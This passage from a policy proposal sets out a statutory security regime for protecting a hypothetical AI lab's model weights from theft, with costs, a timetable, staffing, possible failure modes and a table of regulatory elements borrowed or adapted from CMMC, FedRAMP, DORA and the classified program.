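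Larkfield must report a theft within 72 hours, the same deadline that the 7012 clause sets. Its chief executive certifies the register every year, and employees who report violations can earn a capped award. The False Claims Act still applies to its federal contracts.

Larkfield pays about $150 million a year for its own controls, plus an $11 million fee, modeled on DORA's, for inspectors and testers. Together these come to 1.3% of its revenue. The government pays to vet the custodians, as it does in the classified program. It would also have to pay for most of any SL5 site, because Nevo estimates that building such facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, more than Larkfield's annual revenue. The government would own these sites, and companies would help run them.

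### Timetable and size

The dates assume that Congress acts quickly, which is optimistic.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Larkfield signs the agreement and files its first register; vetting of custodians begins |
| July 2027 | The statute takes effect, and the agency publishes its capability threshold |
| October 2027 | Larkfield finishes deleting extra copies; the agency publishes the final controls |
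| November 2027 | The first custodians complete vetting, if it takes the eight months typical of a Top Secret clearance |
| April 2028 | SL3 deadline; inspections of the four places begin |
| July to September 2028 | First 12-week attack test |
| December 2028 | Larkfield has closed the gaps that the test found, and the agency reports to Congress |
| July 2029 | SL4 deadline for the cluster |

The first full round of checks ends before a new president takes office in January 2029, so the incoming administration would have results to review before deciding whether to continue.

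| Item | Rough count |
|---|---|
| Places with complete weights | 37 at the start, 4 after deletions |
| Other machines in scope | 80 |
| Custodians | 40 |
| Other new security staff at Larkfield | 60 |
| Government inspectors | 8 |
| Private testers on each long attack test | 8 |
| Assessments a year | 4 inspections, 1 long attack test, 3 short ones |

### How the design could fail

The scope could grow until it covers the whole company, as happened when defense contractors marked entire data packages as CUI. The early sign would be a rise in the number of covered machines when Larkfield hasn't added a site or model that explains it. If the 80 machines became 200, the agency should ask what each new one can read or change. Larkfield should be able to request a ruling on any machine and get it within 30 days.

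The assessors may not be good enough, especially in the first years. Gekker and colleagues recommend studying whether different assessors reach the same result, and the agency could start by having two teams inspect the same cloud site separately. If one team finds 12 serious faults and the other finds four, the inspection method isn't ready to be used for deciding fines. It would also be a bad sign if a site passed inspection and testers then stole the decoy within a week.

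Exceptions tend to become permanent because each extension looks harmless, as happened with FedRAMP's old repair plans. The agency should watch for a second extension for the same gap and for a rise in the average age of open gaps. Every exception should have an end date, and the agency's head should have to sign any second extension.

Larkfield could also move weights out of the inspectors' sight, perhaps to a foreign subsidiary or a cloud site it hasn't registered. Inspectors can look for this by comparing its customer traffic with the capacity of its registered computers. If those computers can produce 400,000 tokens a second and customers are receiving 500,000, another copy is probably running elsewhere. It would be harder to detect if Larkfield trained an imitation of the protected model and described it as a separate product, so the capability test has to cover imitations too.

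A new administration could suspend the program, as the Pentagon did with CMMC's outside assessments. The statute makes a formal suspension harder, but it can't make an unwilling agency inspect properly. The agency would probably leave posts unfilled and postpone visits before it announced anything. The law should require it to publish the number of inspections it completes each quarter. Even if no inspector came, Larkfield would still have to report thefts and its chief executive would still have to provide the certificate.

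### Which elements to transfer, adapt or leave

| Element | Source | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72-hour incident report | 7012 clause | Transfer | It applies whether or not anyone has been hurt |
| Same duties for anyone who receives a copy | 7012 clause | Transfer | Cloud companies and evaluators may hold complete weights |
| Definition of protected information | CMMC | Leave | It excludes a lab's own models |
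| The 110 requirements as the main control list | CMMC | Leave | They omit most defenses specific to weights |
| Repair period for gaps | CMMC | Adapt | 180 days is too long for a file that a thief can copy in hours |
| Points score | CMMC | Leave | Minor strengths can't make up for an exposed weight file |
| Yearly signed statement | CMMC | Adapt | The chief executive should certify facts an investigator can check |
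| Assessor chosen and paid by the company | CMMC, FedRAMP | Leave | With so few labs, each client matters too much to the assessor |
| High baseline | FedRAMP | Adapt | It needs added controls and values suited to very large files |
| Boundary around customers' data | FedRAMP | Leave | It misses the training cluster and unreleased models |
| Automated evidence | FedRAMP 20x | Adapt | The regulator should write some of the checks |
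| Loss of government business as the main penalty | CMMC, FedRAMP | Leave | The lab would still have the badly protected weights |
| Duty set by statute | DORA | Transfer | It reaches labs that refuse government work |
| Register of contracts | DORA | Adapt | It should list copies of the weights |
| Test for critical suppliers | DORA | Leave | It measures dependence on a service, which theft doesn't interrupt |
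| Oversight paid for by fees | DORA | Transfer | The lab pays without choosing who checks it |
| Long attack test | DORA | Adapt | It should happen yearly and use a decoy |
| Daily penalty | DORA | Adapt | It should apply to open security gaps as well as to refusals to cooperate |
| Backup and recovery duties | DORA | Leave | Every backup is another copy to steal |
| Steps for limiting foreign owners | Classified program | Adapt | They should restrict access to weights |
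| Citizenship rule for full clearance | Classified program | Leave | It would exclude many of the people who build the models |
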